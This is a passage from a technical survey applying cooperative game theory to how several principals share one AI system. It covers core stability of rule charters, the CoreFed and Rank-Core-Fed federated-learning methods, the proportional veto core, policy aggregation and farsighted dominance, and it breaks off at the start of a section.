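*Core Up-To-One for Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities* (Skowron, 2026) proved the result in the second row by extending harmonic entropy to additive values. In the example with two cycles, suppose each principal's three rules are worth 1, 2/3 and 1/3 to it. B and C would each gain only 1/3 by replacing x with z, so they can no longer block. *Robust Proportionality Axioms for Additive Utilities* (2026) defines a stronger condition that uses payments like those above.

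Requiring each principal to gain at least 1 before a group can block a charter is demanding when one rule matters far more than the rest. Suppose two principals each value a ban on weapons research at 1 and a rule about polite language at 0.05. If the charter has only the politeness rule, they can't block it, because replacing that rule with the ban would gain them only 0.95 each. They could block a charter that gave them nothing, because each would then gain 1 from the ban.

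Under the guarantee in the third row, small groups lose protection. If 100 principals choose 20 rules, a group of five can normally claim one rule. With a factor of 6.24, a group needs at least 32 members to claim one. If the charter has six rules or fewer, even all the principals would be too few to claim one, so the guarantee has no effect.

### The ordinal Lindahl equilibrium

The factor of 6.24 comes from Song and Nguyen's ordinal Lindahl equilibrium, published in March 2026. The previous best factor for general rankings was 32. Their method needs only each principal's ranking of packages, which are sets of rules that may be shorter than the full charter.

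As in an ordinary Lindahl equilibrium, each principal faces its own prices, but its income is a random amount between 0 and 1. At each income, the principal buys its favorite package that it can afford. In one of Song and Nguyen's examples, a principal prefers package a to b and b to c. Package a costs 1/2, and the other two cost 1/3 each. If all incomes are equally likely, the principal buys a with probability 1/2, b with probability 1/6 and nothing with probability 1/3.

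With a fixed income, a tiny change in price could make a principal switch from one package to another, and there might be no equilibrium. Random incomes make the probabilities change smoothly. An equilibrium then consists of prices, demands and an amount of each package such that:

- Each principal's demand for a package is the probability that it buys that package.
- The amount of each package is at least every principal's demand for it, and exceeds a principal's demand only if that principal's price is zero.
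- A central planner with room for k rules could not collect more revenue at these prices by supplying other amounts.

The amounts may include fractions, such as half of one package and a third of another, so the method next uses a lottery to select whole packages. It selects each package with probability equal to its amount, capped at 1, and merges the selected packages into one list. The method leaves enough room beforehand to keep the merged list within k rules.

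In this step, all incomes are close to 1, and a principal counts as represented if it likes the list at least as much as the package it would have bought. If a represented principal prefers some other package to the list, its price for that package must be close to 1, or the principal would have bought that package instead. But if many principals had such high prices for a short package, the planner would have supplied more of it. This limits how many represented principals can prefer any given package.

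Song and Nguyen can make the lottery represent more principals by increasing the supply of packages relative to demand. If α is the ratio of supply to demand, each principal has a probability of at least 1 − e^(−α) of being represented, but a group of represented principals needs more than α + 1 times its share to block. Raising α from 1 to 3 increases the minimum probability from about 63% to about 95% and the multiple needed to block from 2 to 4.

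A better lottery is possible for some kinds of preferences. *Best-of-Both Worlds Proportionality in Structured Committee Elections* (2026) considers a restricted form of single-peaked preferences, in which, roughly, the options lie along a line and voters prefer those near their own position. When voters' approvals fit this pattern, every list that the paper's lottery might draw is in the core.

Principals who want one fixed charter can start with a draw that represents at least as many of them as the average draw does. They then repeat the procedure for those left out, with less room for rules each time, and merge the results. In a simple version, each round represents at least 94% of the remaining principals and has about a quarter as much room as the one before. Everyone is eventually represented, and the factor is 6.67. A more careful version reduces it to 6.24.

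This proves that such a charter exists but does not give a fast way to find it. Song and Nguyen also have a fast method with a factor of 11.6, which works if there are not too many alternatives to compare, for example if each principal judges a charter only by its favorite rule in the charter.

### Which charters fit the model

The model works best for rules that principals can judge separately, such as a list of topics on which the AI should cite its sources. Many charters also contain rules that some principals dislike. Suppose that, in the first example, the four principals who approve a, b and c dislike d, and each disliked rule cancels out one approved rule. The two others block any list without d. The four block any list with d, because it gives each of them a net payoff of at most 1 and they can get 2 by claiming a and b. The core is therefore empty, although each principal still has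 a simple opinion about each rule.

Rules can also contradict each other. One group might use its share to require the AI to keep users' messages private, while another requires it to report signs of abuse. Both groups have a rule they approve, so the list may be in the core, but giving each group its share of the list doesn't determine which rule comes first. The principals have to agree on an order of priority or vote on one.

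A principal might accept a privacy rule only with an exception for emergencies. Principals can't express this by approving rules separately, but they could treat the rule and its exception as one package. They could also rank whole charters, which allows for any such connection between rules. Song and Nguyen's guarantee would then apply only if merging two packages never made the result worse for anyone, and a package that removes the exception would violate this assumption.

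The result also depends on how the principals draft the rules. A group that fits two demands into one long rule uses only one place for both. Limiting the charter's total length in words would reduce this advantage. The results of Skowron and of Song and Nguyen both allow rules to differ in size, so a long rule could take up more of a group's share than a short one.

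## A model trained jointly by several data owners

Principals who train a model together shape its behavior through their data instead of choosing it rule by rule, as they would in a charter. Training adjusts the model's many numerical parameters to fit that data. If the principals' data differ, an adjustment that helps one of them can make the model worse for another.

Suppose three hospitals want a model that reads scans, but privacy law prevents them from pooling patient records. They can use federated learning. A server sends the current model to each hospital, which trains it on its own records and sends back only the changed parameters. The server combines these into a new model and starts another round. The standard method, federated averaging (FedAvg), averages the parameters, often giving more weight to hospitals with more data. It is designed to minimize average loss, where loss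 measures how wrong the model's predictions are. A hospital with unusual patients may therefore get a model that works badly for it.

*Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability* (Ray Chaudhury, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents CoreFed, an early system that trains one shared model so that no group of data owners has a strong reason to leave.

### The scaled-utility core

CoreFed measures owner i's utility from a model θ as

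uᵢ(θ) = M − (owner i's average loss under θ),

where M is a constant slightly larger than the worst possible loss, so that utility is always positive. A coalition S of the n owners blocks θ if there is another model θ' with

(|S|/n) × uᵢ(θ') ≥ uᵢ(θ)

for every member i, and a strict inequality for at least one. With three owners, a pair needs a model that gives each of them about 1.5 times their present utility, and a single owner needs one that more than triples its own. This is the scaled-utility core.

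Ray Chaudhury and colleagues use an example to show why the scaling is necessary. A model consists of n nonnegative numbers that add up to 1, and owner i's utility is the i-th number. Each owner's ideal model gives that owner 1 and everyone else 0. Without scaling, each owner would insist on its own ideal and, as in the first section, the core would be empty. Some owner always gets 1/n or less, so no model can be stable unless the definition reduces a lone owner's utility to 1/n of its original value.

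With three owners, the model (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) is then in the core. A pair could get 1/2 each from another model, but that 1/2 scales down to the 1/3 each already has. No other model is stable, because it would give some owner less than 1/3.

### The training rule

If every owner's loss is a convex function of the model's parameters, as in linear and logistic regression, the model with the largest product of utilities is in the scaled-utility core. (The ratio bound from the section on dividing effort proves this.) To find it, CoreFed maximizes the sum of the logarithms of the utilities, whose gradient is

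Σ ∇uᵢ(θ) / uᵢ(θ).

The weight on each owner's gradient is therefore inversely proportional to that owner's utility. Owners report their current loss along with their changes to the model, and the server divides each owner's changes by M minus that loss before averaging them. For example, utilities of 0.25 and 3.25 give weights of 4 and about 0.3. An owner could gain influence by overstating its loss, and the server would find this hard to detect because it never sees the data.

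A stable model also exists under a weaker condition than convex losses. A model θ satisfies the ratio bound and is in the core if no model d gives a higher value of Σ uᵢ(d)/uᵢ(θ) than θ itself does. Ray Chaudhury and colleagues use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that such a model exists if utilities are continuous and, for any positive weights on the owners, the models with the highest weighted total utility form a convex set.

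### Experiments with three owners

Ray Chaudhury and colleagues compared CoreFed with FedAvg on three public datasets: Adult (census records), MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). They divided each dataset among three owners so that each had a different mix of categories. They used logistic regression for Adult, a small neural network for the other two, and a larger network, VGG-11, in a further test on CIFAR-10. The table gives each owner's utility under FedAvg, followed by its utility under CoreFed:

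| Test | Owner A | Owner B | Owner C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2.59 → 2.62 | 0.77 → 0.90 | 1.46 → 1.53 |
| MNIST | 0.34 → 0.36 | 0.29 → 0.41 | 0.92 → 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 0.63 → 0.73 | 1.40 → 1.35 | 0.51 → 0.71 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 0.25 → 1.63 | 3.25 → 3.17 | 3.46 → 3.32 |

The worst-off owner gained in every test. With VGG-11, owner A gained 1.38, while B lost 0.08 and C lost 0.14. In a test with ten owners, the lowest utility rose from 1.15 to 1.42, but four owners lost a little.

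As evidence that CoreFed's model is stable, the researchers divided each owner's utility under FedAvg by its utility under CoreFed and added the ratios. With VGG-11, the sum is about 2.2. A coalition could block CoreFed's model by switching to FedAvg's only if the sum were more than 3, so no coalition can.

In two of the table's four tests, a coalition would block FedAvg's model by switching to CoreFed's. With VGG-11, owner A would do so alone, because a third of the 1.63 it gets from CoreFed is about 0.54, more than the 0.25 it gets from FedAvg. On Adult, all three owners prefer CoreFed's model, so they block FedAvg's together. In the other two tests, no coalition gains enough to block, so those results do not show that FedAvg's model was unstable.

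### Limits of the stability check

The experiments compared CoreFed's model with only one of the many that a coalition could choose. On MNIST, M was 1, so owners A and B would block CoreFed's model if another one reduced their losses below about 0.46 and 0.38 respectively. Ray Chaudhury, Murhekar and colleagues (*Fair Federated Learning via the Proportional Veto Core*, 2024) later trained a similar network for ten owners of rotated digits, and its average loss was about 0.08. They divided the data differently, but the low loss suggests that A and B could have found a model good enough to block CoreFed's.

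Zhang, Malekmohammadi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional Fairness in Federated Learning*, tested a very similar method, PropFair, more thoroughly. They measured utility by accuracy, so the ratio bound means that no other model can produce a positive average percentage change in the owners' accuracy. They took PropFair's model for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, and trained it further with four other methods. Three of these lowered accuracy by between 0.67% and 1.01% on average, and one raised it by 0.05%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check every possible model. Training a model to benefit a single coalition would be a more direct test, but none of the four methods does this.

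The ratio bound is also a stronger condition than stability. Ray Chaudhury and colleagues derive it from the case in which all the owners deviate together, but stability in that case implies only Pareto optimality, meaning that no other model is better for some owners and at least as good for the rest. Suppose two owners each get 1 from the current model, and the only alternative gives them 1.9 and 0.9. Neither owner can block alone, because it would need a model that gives it more than 2, and they cannot block together because the second owner would lose. The current model is therefore stable, but the ratios add up to 2.8, which exceeds the bound of 2. The theorem about convex losses still holds because its proof derives the bound differently.

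### Neural networks

The theorem does not cover neural networks, because their losses are not convex. For these, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues prove a guarantee that applies only to models within some distance d of the trained one. Within that distance, no coalition can exceed the usual threshold for blocking by a factor of k or more, where k is greater than 1. If training has fully converged,

d = √(2(k − 1)n / (β Σ 1/uᵢ)),

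where β limits how sharply the utilities can curve.

If β is 100 and k is 1.1, d is about 0.07 with the utilities from the VGG-11 test. This is the distance across all the network's parameters combined, so a coalition that trained its own network from scratch would almost certainly end up farther away. As k approaches 1, the value that would rule out all blocking, d shrinks to 0.

An example from the 2024 paper by Ray Chaudhury and colleagues shows that no method could guarantee more than this for every neural network. In it, a model is a single number from 0 to 1. Owner A's utility is 1 when the number is 0, falls to 0 as the number rises to 0.1, and stays at 0 beyond that. Owner B's utility is the mirror image, with its peak at 1. Every model gives at least one owner nothing, and that owner would block it, so the core is empty. A lottery between the two extreme models would be stable, but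 it would leave one owner with a useless model.

### Whose data a coalition can use

Ray Chaudhury and colleagues introduce a blocking coalition as a group that trains a model on its own data. But their formal definition lets the coalition choose any model, even one it could train only with everyone's data, and then scales down the coalition's utility. This scaled utility can be far from what the coalition would get by leaving.

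For example, suppose owner C in the VGG-11 test has enough data to train a model worth 3.4 to it. CoreFed's model gives it 3.32, so it would do better by leaving. But the scaled-utility core counts C's own model at only a third of its value, about 1.1, so C does not block. An owner with twenty photographs, however, can block by proposing an excellent model that it could never train.

CoreFed can also weight the owners, for instance by how much data they contribute. If C had 80% of the total weight, its own model would count as 0.8 × 3.4, or about 2.7. This is closer to C's real alternative but still too low for C to block.

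### The choice of M

Adding the same amount to all of an owner's utilities does not change which models it prefers, but it can change which coalitions block. Suppose two of three owners have a loss of 1 and could reduce it to 0 by leaving:

| M | Utility now | Utility after leaving | After scaling by 2/3 | Does the pair block? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 2.67 | No |

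The pair blocks only if M is less than 3. The larger M is, the harder it is for a coalition to block, because the same reduction in loss is a smaller fraction of its utility. If M is large enough, only the coalition of all the owners can block, so nearly any efficient model counts as stable.

A large M also makes CoreFed behave like FedAvg, since the weights 1/(M − loss) become almost equal. Zhang and colleagues show this for PropFair, which uses the same formula in training. If M is too small, an owner whose loss is close to M gets a very large weight, and the logarithm is undefined if the loss is larger than M. PropFair avoids this by replacing the logarithm with a straight line when the loss gets too close to M.

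The reported value of M for CIFAR-10 is 3, but the VGG-11 test must have used an M of at least 3.46. Its utilities include 3.25 and 3.46, and a utility cannot exceed M because a loss cannot be negative. If M had been 0.44 higher than the value used, owner A could not have blocked FedAvg's model by switching to CoreFed's. If M was below 4.75, no single owner or pair could have blocked CoreFed's model, because even a loss of 0 would not have given them enough utility.

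The choice of M also affects a main argument for this version of the core, that it protects owners with good data from an owner with bad data. In an example from Ray Chaudhury and colleagues, the third owner's data are so noisy that no model fits them well. With numbers filled in, model 1 gives losses of 1, 1 and 1,000, and model 2 gives losses of 10, 10 and 900. FedAvg prefers model 2 because its total loss is lower, although the first two owners do much worse. They argue that core stability rules out model 2, but this depends on the constants:

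| Constants for A, B and C | Utilities under model 1 | Utilities under model 2 | Which model is stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11, 11 and 1,200 | 10, 10 and 200 | 1, 1 and 300 | Model 1 |
| 1,200 for all | 1,199, 1,199 and 200 | 1,190, 1,190 and 300 | Both |
| 1,001 for all | 1,000, 1,000 and 1 | 991, 991 and 101 | Model 2 |

The argument works in the first row, where A and B each have a constant close to their own worst loss. The experiments used the same constant for all the owners of a dataset. When the researchers added noise to some owners' photographs, CoreFed raised the utility of the owner with the noisiest data from 1.42 to 1.95 and slightly lowered the utilities of the other two owners.

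The survey *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) repeats the claim that the core is robust to poor data because it is scale-invariant. Multiplying one owner's utilities by a constant does not change the core, but M is added to the utilities, so scale invariance does not help with it.

### Later work

In a 2024 paper, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues call the assumptions behind CoreFed's guarantee impractical and replace utilities with rankings of models (see the next section).

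In *Does Egalitarian Fairness Lead to Instability?*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024) study whether owners with a lot of data would stay if the shared model performed about equally well for every owner, which can mean a worse model for them. They calculate how equal the results can be before a coalition of owners would leave, depending on how much the owners' datasets differ in size and how altruistic the owners are. They conclude that this kind of fairness does not always make cooperation unstable.

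For data owners who can pay each other, *Toward a Sustainable Federated Learning Ecosystem* (Ni, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the gains from joint training using the least core, which minimizes the dissatisfaction of the most dissatisfied group. The paper applies this method to network intrusion detection systems.

*Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning* (2026) lets each coalition train its own model and does not assume that merging two coalitions always reduces their losses. Its main test, Nash stability, requires that no owner can gain by joining another coalition or working alone. A second version counts a move to another coalition only if every member there accepts the newcomer. Both versions cover moves by single owners, not by several owners leaving together. The owners end up with several models, which does not help principals who need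 to share one.

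## Choosing an AI's policy from rankings alone

CoreFed's results depended on the constant M because the scaled-utility core multiplies utilities. But the core of a game without side payments depends only on how each principal ranks the outcomes. If we change a principal's payoffs without changing that ranking, the same coalitions block the same outcomes. Economists call this property ordinal invariance.

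### Why only the order matters

Suppose we replace each payoff xᵢ with fᵢ(xᵢ), where fᵢ is a strictly increasing function that can differ from one principal to the next. If coalition S could secure payoffs y before, it can now secure the payoffs fᵢ(yᵢ). Since fᵢ is increasing,

fᵢ(yᵢ) > fᵢ(xᵢ) exactly when yᵢ > xᵢ.

Coalition S therefore blocks the same outcomes after the change as before, so the core contains the same outcomes, with only their numbers changed.

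Scarf's condition survives for the same reason. The weights of a balanced family depend only on who belongs to which coalition. A coalition can attain a list of payoffs in the old game exactly when it can attain the converted list in the new one, so a balanced game stays balanced. (The technical conditions also carry over if each function is continuous and takes every value.)

The core with side payments depends on more than the principals' rankings. In game 1, the shared AI gave each principal 1, and each pair could get 3 for one member and 0 for the other. If we change every 1 to a 2 and leave the 0s and 3s alone, nobody's ranking changes. Without payments, the shared AI is stable in both versions. With payments, the core was empty, but it now contains (2, 2, 2) because the shared AI's total has risen from 3 to 6.

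Lotteries also make the payoff scale matter. If we replace every payoff in game 2 with its square root, the equal lottery over the three lopsided AIs is no longer stable, because it gives each principal only about 0.8, while A and B could get 1.4 and 1 by leaving. The square roots describe principals who dislike risk, so this is a different game. Changing uᵢ to auᵢ + b, with a positive, still does not affect stability, because expected payoffs change in the same way as certain ones. Each principal can have its own a and b, so we still never compare one principal's gain with another's.

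### The proportional veto core

Ordinal invariance does not determine what a coalition is entitled to, but in 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin proposed a way to do so using only rankings. Under his proposal, a group with 30% of the principals should be able to veto roughly 30% of the options.

Kondratev and Ianovski (2024), in *Veto Core Consistent Preference Aggregation*, give the exact definition. With m options and n principals, a coalition T has

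v(T) = ⌈m|T|/n⌉ − 1

vetoes, where the brackets mean rounding up. T blocks an option x if all its members prefer every option in some set B to x, and T has enough vetoes to eliminate everything outside B. The proportional veto core contains the options that no coalition blocks.

Suppose A, B and C rank four policies for their AI:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | a | b | c | d |
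| B | b | c | a | d |
| C | c | a | b | d |

Majority voting cycles among a, b and c. Under the veto rule, one principal has one veto, a pair has two and all three have three. Any principal alone can block d. To block a, B and C would need two options that they both prefer to a, but they have only c. For the same reason, b and c can't be blocked either, so a, b and c are all in the veto core.

The principals can choose one of them by taking turns vetoing their least favorite remaining policy. If A goes first, it vetoes d, B then vetoes a, and C vetoes b, which leaves c, A's third choice. Going first is a disadvantage here because A uses its veto on d, which the others would have eliminated anyway. If A vetoed c instead and the others still followed the rule, A would get a.

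When there is one more option than there are principals, as here, the option that survives sincere vetoes is always in the core. Suppose x survives and a coalition T tries to block it with a set B. Each member of T used its veto while x was still available, so it vetoed an option it liked less than x. Neither x nor any of those vetoed options can be in B, so at least |T| + 1 options are outside B. T has only |T| vetoes, so it cannot rule them all out.

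For other numbers of options, Moulin gave the principals tokens for eliminating copies of each option. *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) explains that the options this procedure can elect are exactly those in the veto core, so the core is never empty. *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020) gives a fast algorithm for finding all of these options.

Kondratev and Ianovski also study a method that needs no order of play. All principals "eat" their lowest-ranked remaining option at the same speed, and the last option to disappear wins. In the example, all three principals eat d together, then each eats a different policy, so a, b and c tie.

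All members of a blocking coalition must prefer the same set B. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) shows what happens without this requirement. Two voters rank three options in opposite orders, and each vetoes the other's favorite, which leaves the middle option. If they could also block the middle option because each prefers a different option to it, no option would remain.

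The veto core protects minorities, but it can exclude the option that a majority likes best. In an example from Kondratev and Ianovski with five voters and six options, three voters have the same first choice, which the other two rank last. The veto core excludes that option and contains only one, which nobody ranks higher than third. This outcome is reasonable for an agreement that any party could leave, but a majority might find it hard to accept.

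### Data owners who rank models

Ray Chaudhury and colleagues applied the veto core to federated learning in 2024. A jointly trained model has infinitely many possible versions, so they measure sets of models by volume instead of counting options. A model's rank for an owner is the fraction of all models that the owner likes no more than that one. A coalition T of the n owners blocks a model if there is a set of models that every member prefers to it, and that set makes up at least 1 − |T|/n + ε of the total volume, where ε is a small margin.

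A stable model provably exists under very mild conditions, which cover neural networks. Each of the n owners in turn eliminates its least favorite models, removing slightly less than 1/n of the original total volume. Some models remain after the last turn, and no coalition can block them, for much the same reason as with a finite list.

This solves the existence problem from the previous section, where each owner's utility was positive only near its own end of the range from 0 to 1 and the scaled-utility core was empty. But the solution may not satisfy the owners. The model at 0 is in the veto core, although it is ideal for A and useless for B. To block it, B would have to prefer more than half of the models to it, but B prefers only a tenth. The model has a rank of 0.9 for B because 90% of models are equally useless to B.

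The veto core does better when one owner disagrees with many others. In another of their examples, nine of ten owners want the same model and the tenth wants the opposite. CoreFed's notion of stability would give the tenth owner a tenth of its highest possible utility by reducing the other nine to a tenth of theirs. The veto core gives the nine about 90% of their maximum and the tenth only about 1%.

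Nobody can rank all possible neural networks, so their algorithm, Rank-Core-Fed, works with a sample:

1. The owners train a model with FedAvg.
2. Each owner creates variants of it by moving the parameters in the direction that most improves its own results.
3. The owners take turns to eliminate their least favorite variants, until only as many remain as there are owners.
4. The server picks the remaining variant with the highest total utility.

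Ray Chaudhury and colleagues tested this with ten owners of handwritten digits and 100 owners of small photographs, and rotated the owners' images by different angles to make their data differ. The table gives the final model's rank for the owner who ranked it lowest:

| Images | Differences between owners | FedAvg | CoreFed | q-FFL (another fairness method) | Rank-Core-Fed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
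| Digits | Large | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Digits | Medium | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Digits | Small | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Photographs | Large | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Photographs | Medium | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Photographs | Small | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Rank-Core-Fed came first every time, and its total utility was within about 1% of the other methods'. However, the ranks compare each model only with variants near the FedAvg model and the models from the other methods. A rank of 0.95 therefore does not mean that an owner prefers the model to 95% of all possible models, although the paper suggests it does. The test also scores every method by the quantity Rank-Core-Fed was designed to improve, so it does not measure how much more accurate the model became for the worst-off owner.

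### Policies as points in a polytope

*Policy Aggregation* applies the same idea to an AI that acts over time. The principals agree on how the world works but give the AI different rewards. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are how often the AI would be in each situation and take each action there. These points form a polytope, a many-dimensional shape with flat sides. A principal's expected reward is a weighted sum of the point's coordinates, so the policies the principal likes less than a given one all lie on one side of a flat cut through the polytope.

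A coalition's veto power is again a share of the volume of possible policies. Each of the n principals in turn removes the policies it likes least, which make up slightly less than 1/n of the original volume. The algorithm finds where to make each cut by repeatedly estimating volumes. After the last cut, it picks the remaining policy with the highest total reward. The theorem on federated learning implies that a policy in the core exists.

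The order of the cuts can matter a great deal. Suppose the AI divides its time among three goals, one each for A, B and C, so the possible policies form a triangle. If A cuts first and C last, A's goal gets about 18% of the time, B's 24% and C's 58%. An equal split is also in the veto core, but this procedure doesn't produce it.

The paper also studies quantile fairness, which requires every principal to like the policy at least as well as a fraction q of all policies. A policy with q of at least 1/e, or about 37%, always exists, however many principals there are. The proof uses the polytope's center of mass. By Grünbaum's inequality, any flat cut through the center of mass of a convex shape in d dimensions leaves at least

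(d/(d + 1))^d

of the volume on each side, and this fraction is always more than 1/e. Each principal therefore likes the policy at the center better than at least that share of the others. (The same inequality limited the vote against the average policy in the discussion of the 64 percent rule.)

No better guarantee is possible in general. If each principal wants the AI to avoid a different action, some principal has to put up with at least an average amount of the action it dislikes, and the bound is then exact. (The paper's own example gives each principal a favorite action instead, but an equal split does better than the bound in that case.)

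With three or more principals, 1/e is more than the 1/n that the veto core guarantees each principal. But quantile fairness gives large groups no extra weight. If nine principals want the AI to work on one goal and a tenth prefers another, the policy with the highest q splits the AI's time equally between the two goals, whereas the veto core gives the nine principals' goal 90% of the time.

*Policy Aggregation* tests several rules on a simulated AI that inspects five warehouses, one at a time, to prevent accidents. The principals care about different warehouses, and their penalties for accidents are on different scales. The Gini index measures inequality in their results, from 0 for complete equality:

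| Rule | Five principals, one warehouse each | Ten principals, random warehouses |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total reward (utilitarian) | 0.439 | 0.202 |
| Highest reward for the worst-off (egalitarian) | 0.286 | 0.213 |
| Most principals who rank it in their top 20% | 0.123 | 0.135 |
| Most principals who rank it in their top 10% | 0.079 | 0.126 |
| Highest sum of ranks (Borda) | 0.023 | 0.103 |
| Highest q (max-quantile) | 0.019 | 0.063 |

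The experiments did not test the veto core. The utilitarian and egalitarian rules used rewards on arbitrary scales, while the Gini index used rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1 for each principal. The results therefore show that adding up incomparable numbers is a bad idea, but not how the utilitarian rule would do with the rescaled rewards. With ten principals, max-quantile's greater equality came with a lower geometric mean reward than Borda's (0.647 compared with 0.680).

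### Later versions of the veto core

In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) use the veto core to choose a statement that a divided group can accept. A language model can write an unlimited number of statements, so they measure the size of a set of statements by the probability that the model would produce one of them. Their algorithm draws a sample of statements, then repeatedly asks a random voter to eliminate their least favorite, until one is left.

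The required sample size depends on the margin ε and the accepted risk of failure, but not on the number of voters. For a margin of 0.1 and a 5% risk, the formula requires about 10,800 statements, too many for people to compare. In the experiments, 20 statements were enough. A language model played 100 voters with different backgrounds and wrote a statement for each. The voting rules used only 20 voters and 20 statements. The researchers then calculated the smallest ε at which no coalition of the 100 could block the winner.

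A rule based on vetoes averaged 0.0014 or less on all six political topics. The Schulze rule, a majority method used by an AI mediator called the Habermas machine, averaged between 0.003 and 0.011. Choosing the statement with the most first places did worse than choosing at random. Compromise statements written by a language model did fairly well with a mixed population but much worse when all the voters were conservative. The voters were all simulated, but Chooi and colleagues found the same order among the voting rules in data from real elections and surveys.

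Other recent work changes how much each group can veto. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) discusses a rule that makes an option harder to veto if many voters rank it among their top k. Raising k shifts the rule from favoring the majority to protecting minorities. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) proposes a version that lets half the voters block anything they disapprove of, without doubling the power of every small group. Under this version, 10% of the voters can veto about 11% of the options, and 30% can veto about 43%. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) extends the veto core to lists of options, for principals who have to choose several rules at once.

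### How the description of the options affects the result

Each principal can veto a share of the options, so its power depends on which options are included. Suppose principal 1 ranks three policies b, c, a, and principal 2 ranks them a, b, c. Each has one veto, and only b is in the core. Kondratev and Ianovski show that adding a policy d that both rank last brings a into the core as well. Each principal still has only one veto, and principal 1 can now use it to rule out d but not a. Principal 2 could therefore gain by proposing d, because it ranks a first.

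Volume has the same weakness. If A and B share an AI that divides its time between their two goals, an equal split is the only stable policy. Now suppose the AI can serve B's goal in two equally good ways and the model lists them as separate actions. The possible policies then form a triangle instead of a line, and more of them favor B. The stable policy gives A's goal 29% of the time, although only the description has changed.

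Chooi and colleagues make this choice explicit by letting the group decide how much weight each option gets. For example, it could draw a random voter and use an option written from that voter's point of view. This prevents anyone from padding the list with options nobody supports, but the principals have to agree on the weights before they can agree on a policy.

### The case for comparing utilities

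Rankings also leave out how much a principal cares. Suppose the rankings of a, b, c and d come from these payoffs, on a scale that all three principals accept as common:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 8 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

C might be a hospital that could work with either a or c but would have to close a ward under b. If C vetoes first and everyone vetoes sincerely, b wins. A and B together gain only 2 from b compared with c, while C loses 9. No method that uses rankings alone can take these amounts into account, because the rankings would be the same if C hardly cared.

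The usual objection to such comparisons, which *Policy Aggregation* repeats, is that they have no universal scale. A principal would behave the same way if its rewards were doubled, so we cannot infer their scale from its behavior, but doubling them can change which policy has the highest total. Yet people often have to compare needs without a universal scale, as a nurse does when deciding which patient to treat first. Rescaling every principal's payoffs to run from 0 to 1 still makes a comparison, because it assumes that the difference between the best and worst policies matters equally to everyone, whether a principal's survival or its convenience is at stake.

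A stronger objection is that principals can exaggerate. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026), which studies agents that adjust their policies in response to each other, finds that doubling an agent's rewards doubles its contribution under a rule that uses the size of rewards, but that its contribution stays bounded under a rule that uses only comparisons. Rankings limit how much influence a principal can gain by claiming to care more, though they do not remove the incentive to misreport, as A's veto of c showed.

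The principals could combine the two approaches by using rankings to find the veto core and then comparing utilities to choose within it. In the example, they would rule out d and choose c, whose total is 13, compared with 12 for a and 6 for b. Rank-Core-Fed and the algorithm in *Policy Aggregation* already end similarly, by picking the highest total among the options that survive the vetoes. A principal that exaggerates its utilities could still change which of these options wins, but could not bring back one that the vetoes had eliminated.

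## Chains of defection that principals foresee

The core depends only on whether a coalition's members gain as soon as they leave. The recursive core also lets the principals left behind reorganize. But a departure can start a longer chain that includes further moves by those who left, and principals who foresee the chain will care about where it ends.

In two invented examples, A, B and C start with a shared AI worth 3 to each of them:

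| | Agreement | First move | Second move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | (3, 3, 3) | A and B leave: (4, 4, 1) | C launches a rival: (1, 1, 2) |
| Example 2 | (3, 3, 3) | A quits, which ends the shared AI: (2, 2, 2) | A and B regroup without C: (4, 4, 0) |

In example 1, the only possible moves are for A and B to leave the agreement together and for C then to launch a rival. A and B block the agreement because leaving gives each of them 4. C's rival then reduces their payoffs to 1 each, so they stay if they foresee it. Unlike some threats that the alpha rule allows, C's response is credible, because it raises C's own payoff from 1 to 2. The core contains only the final outcome, (1, 1, 2), because nobody can change it, although all three prefer the original agreement.

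In example 2, the contract lets principals quit one at a time but not in pairs. A loses by quitting alone, so the agreement is in the core. But if A foresees that it can then regroup with B, it quits and ends up with 4.

### Farsighted dominance

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave a partial answer in 1944. One outcome dominates another if a coalition can move directly from the second to the first and all its members gain. In a stable set, no outcome dominates another, and each outcome outside it is dominated by at least one inside it. In example 1, the stable set consists of (3, 3, 3) and (1, 1, 2). It excludes (4, 4, 1) because C would move on from there, so A and B's objection to the agreement has no lasting effect.

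John Harsanyi objected that A and B might leave because of what C does next. Suppose C's rival led to (3.5, 3.5, 2) instead. A and B would then gain from the whole chain, but the agreement would still be in the stable set, because the only outcome that directly dominates it is the temporary one. He therefore proposed taking indirect dominance into account in *An Equilibrium-Point Interpretation of Stable Sets and a Proposed Alternative Definition* (1974).

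In the modern definition, outcome y farsightedly dominates outcome x if a chain of moves leads from x to y, and at every step:

- some coalition has the power to make the move, and
- every member of that coalition gets strictly more in y than in the outcome it is moving away from.

Payoffs along the way don't matter. In example 2, (4, 4, 0) farsightedly dominates the agreement, because A prefers 4 to 3 when it quits, and A and B prefer 4 to 2 when they regroup. In example 1, (1, 1, 2) does not, because A and B would end up with less than 3.

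To use this definition, we need to know where a chain stops. It stops at a stable outcome, but stability is what we are trying to determine. Researchers have dealt with this circularity in several ways.

### The largest consistent set

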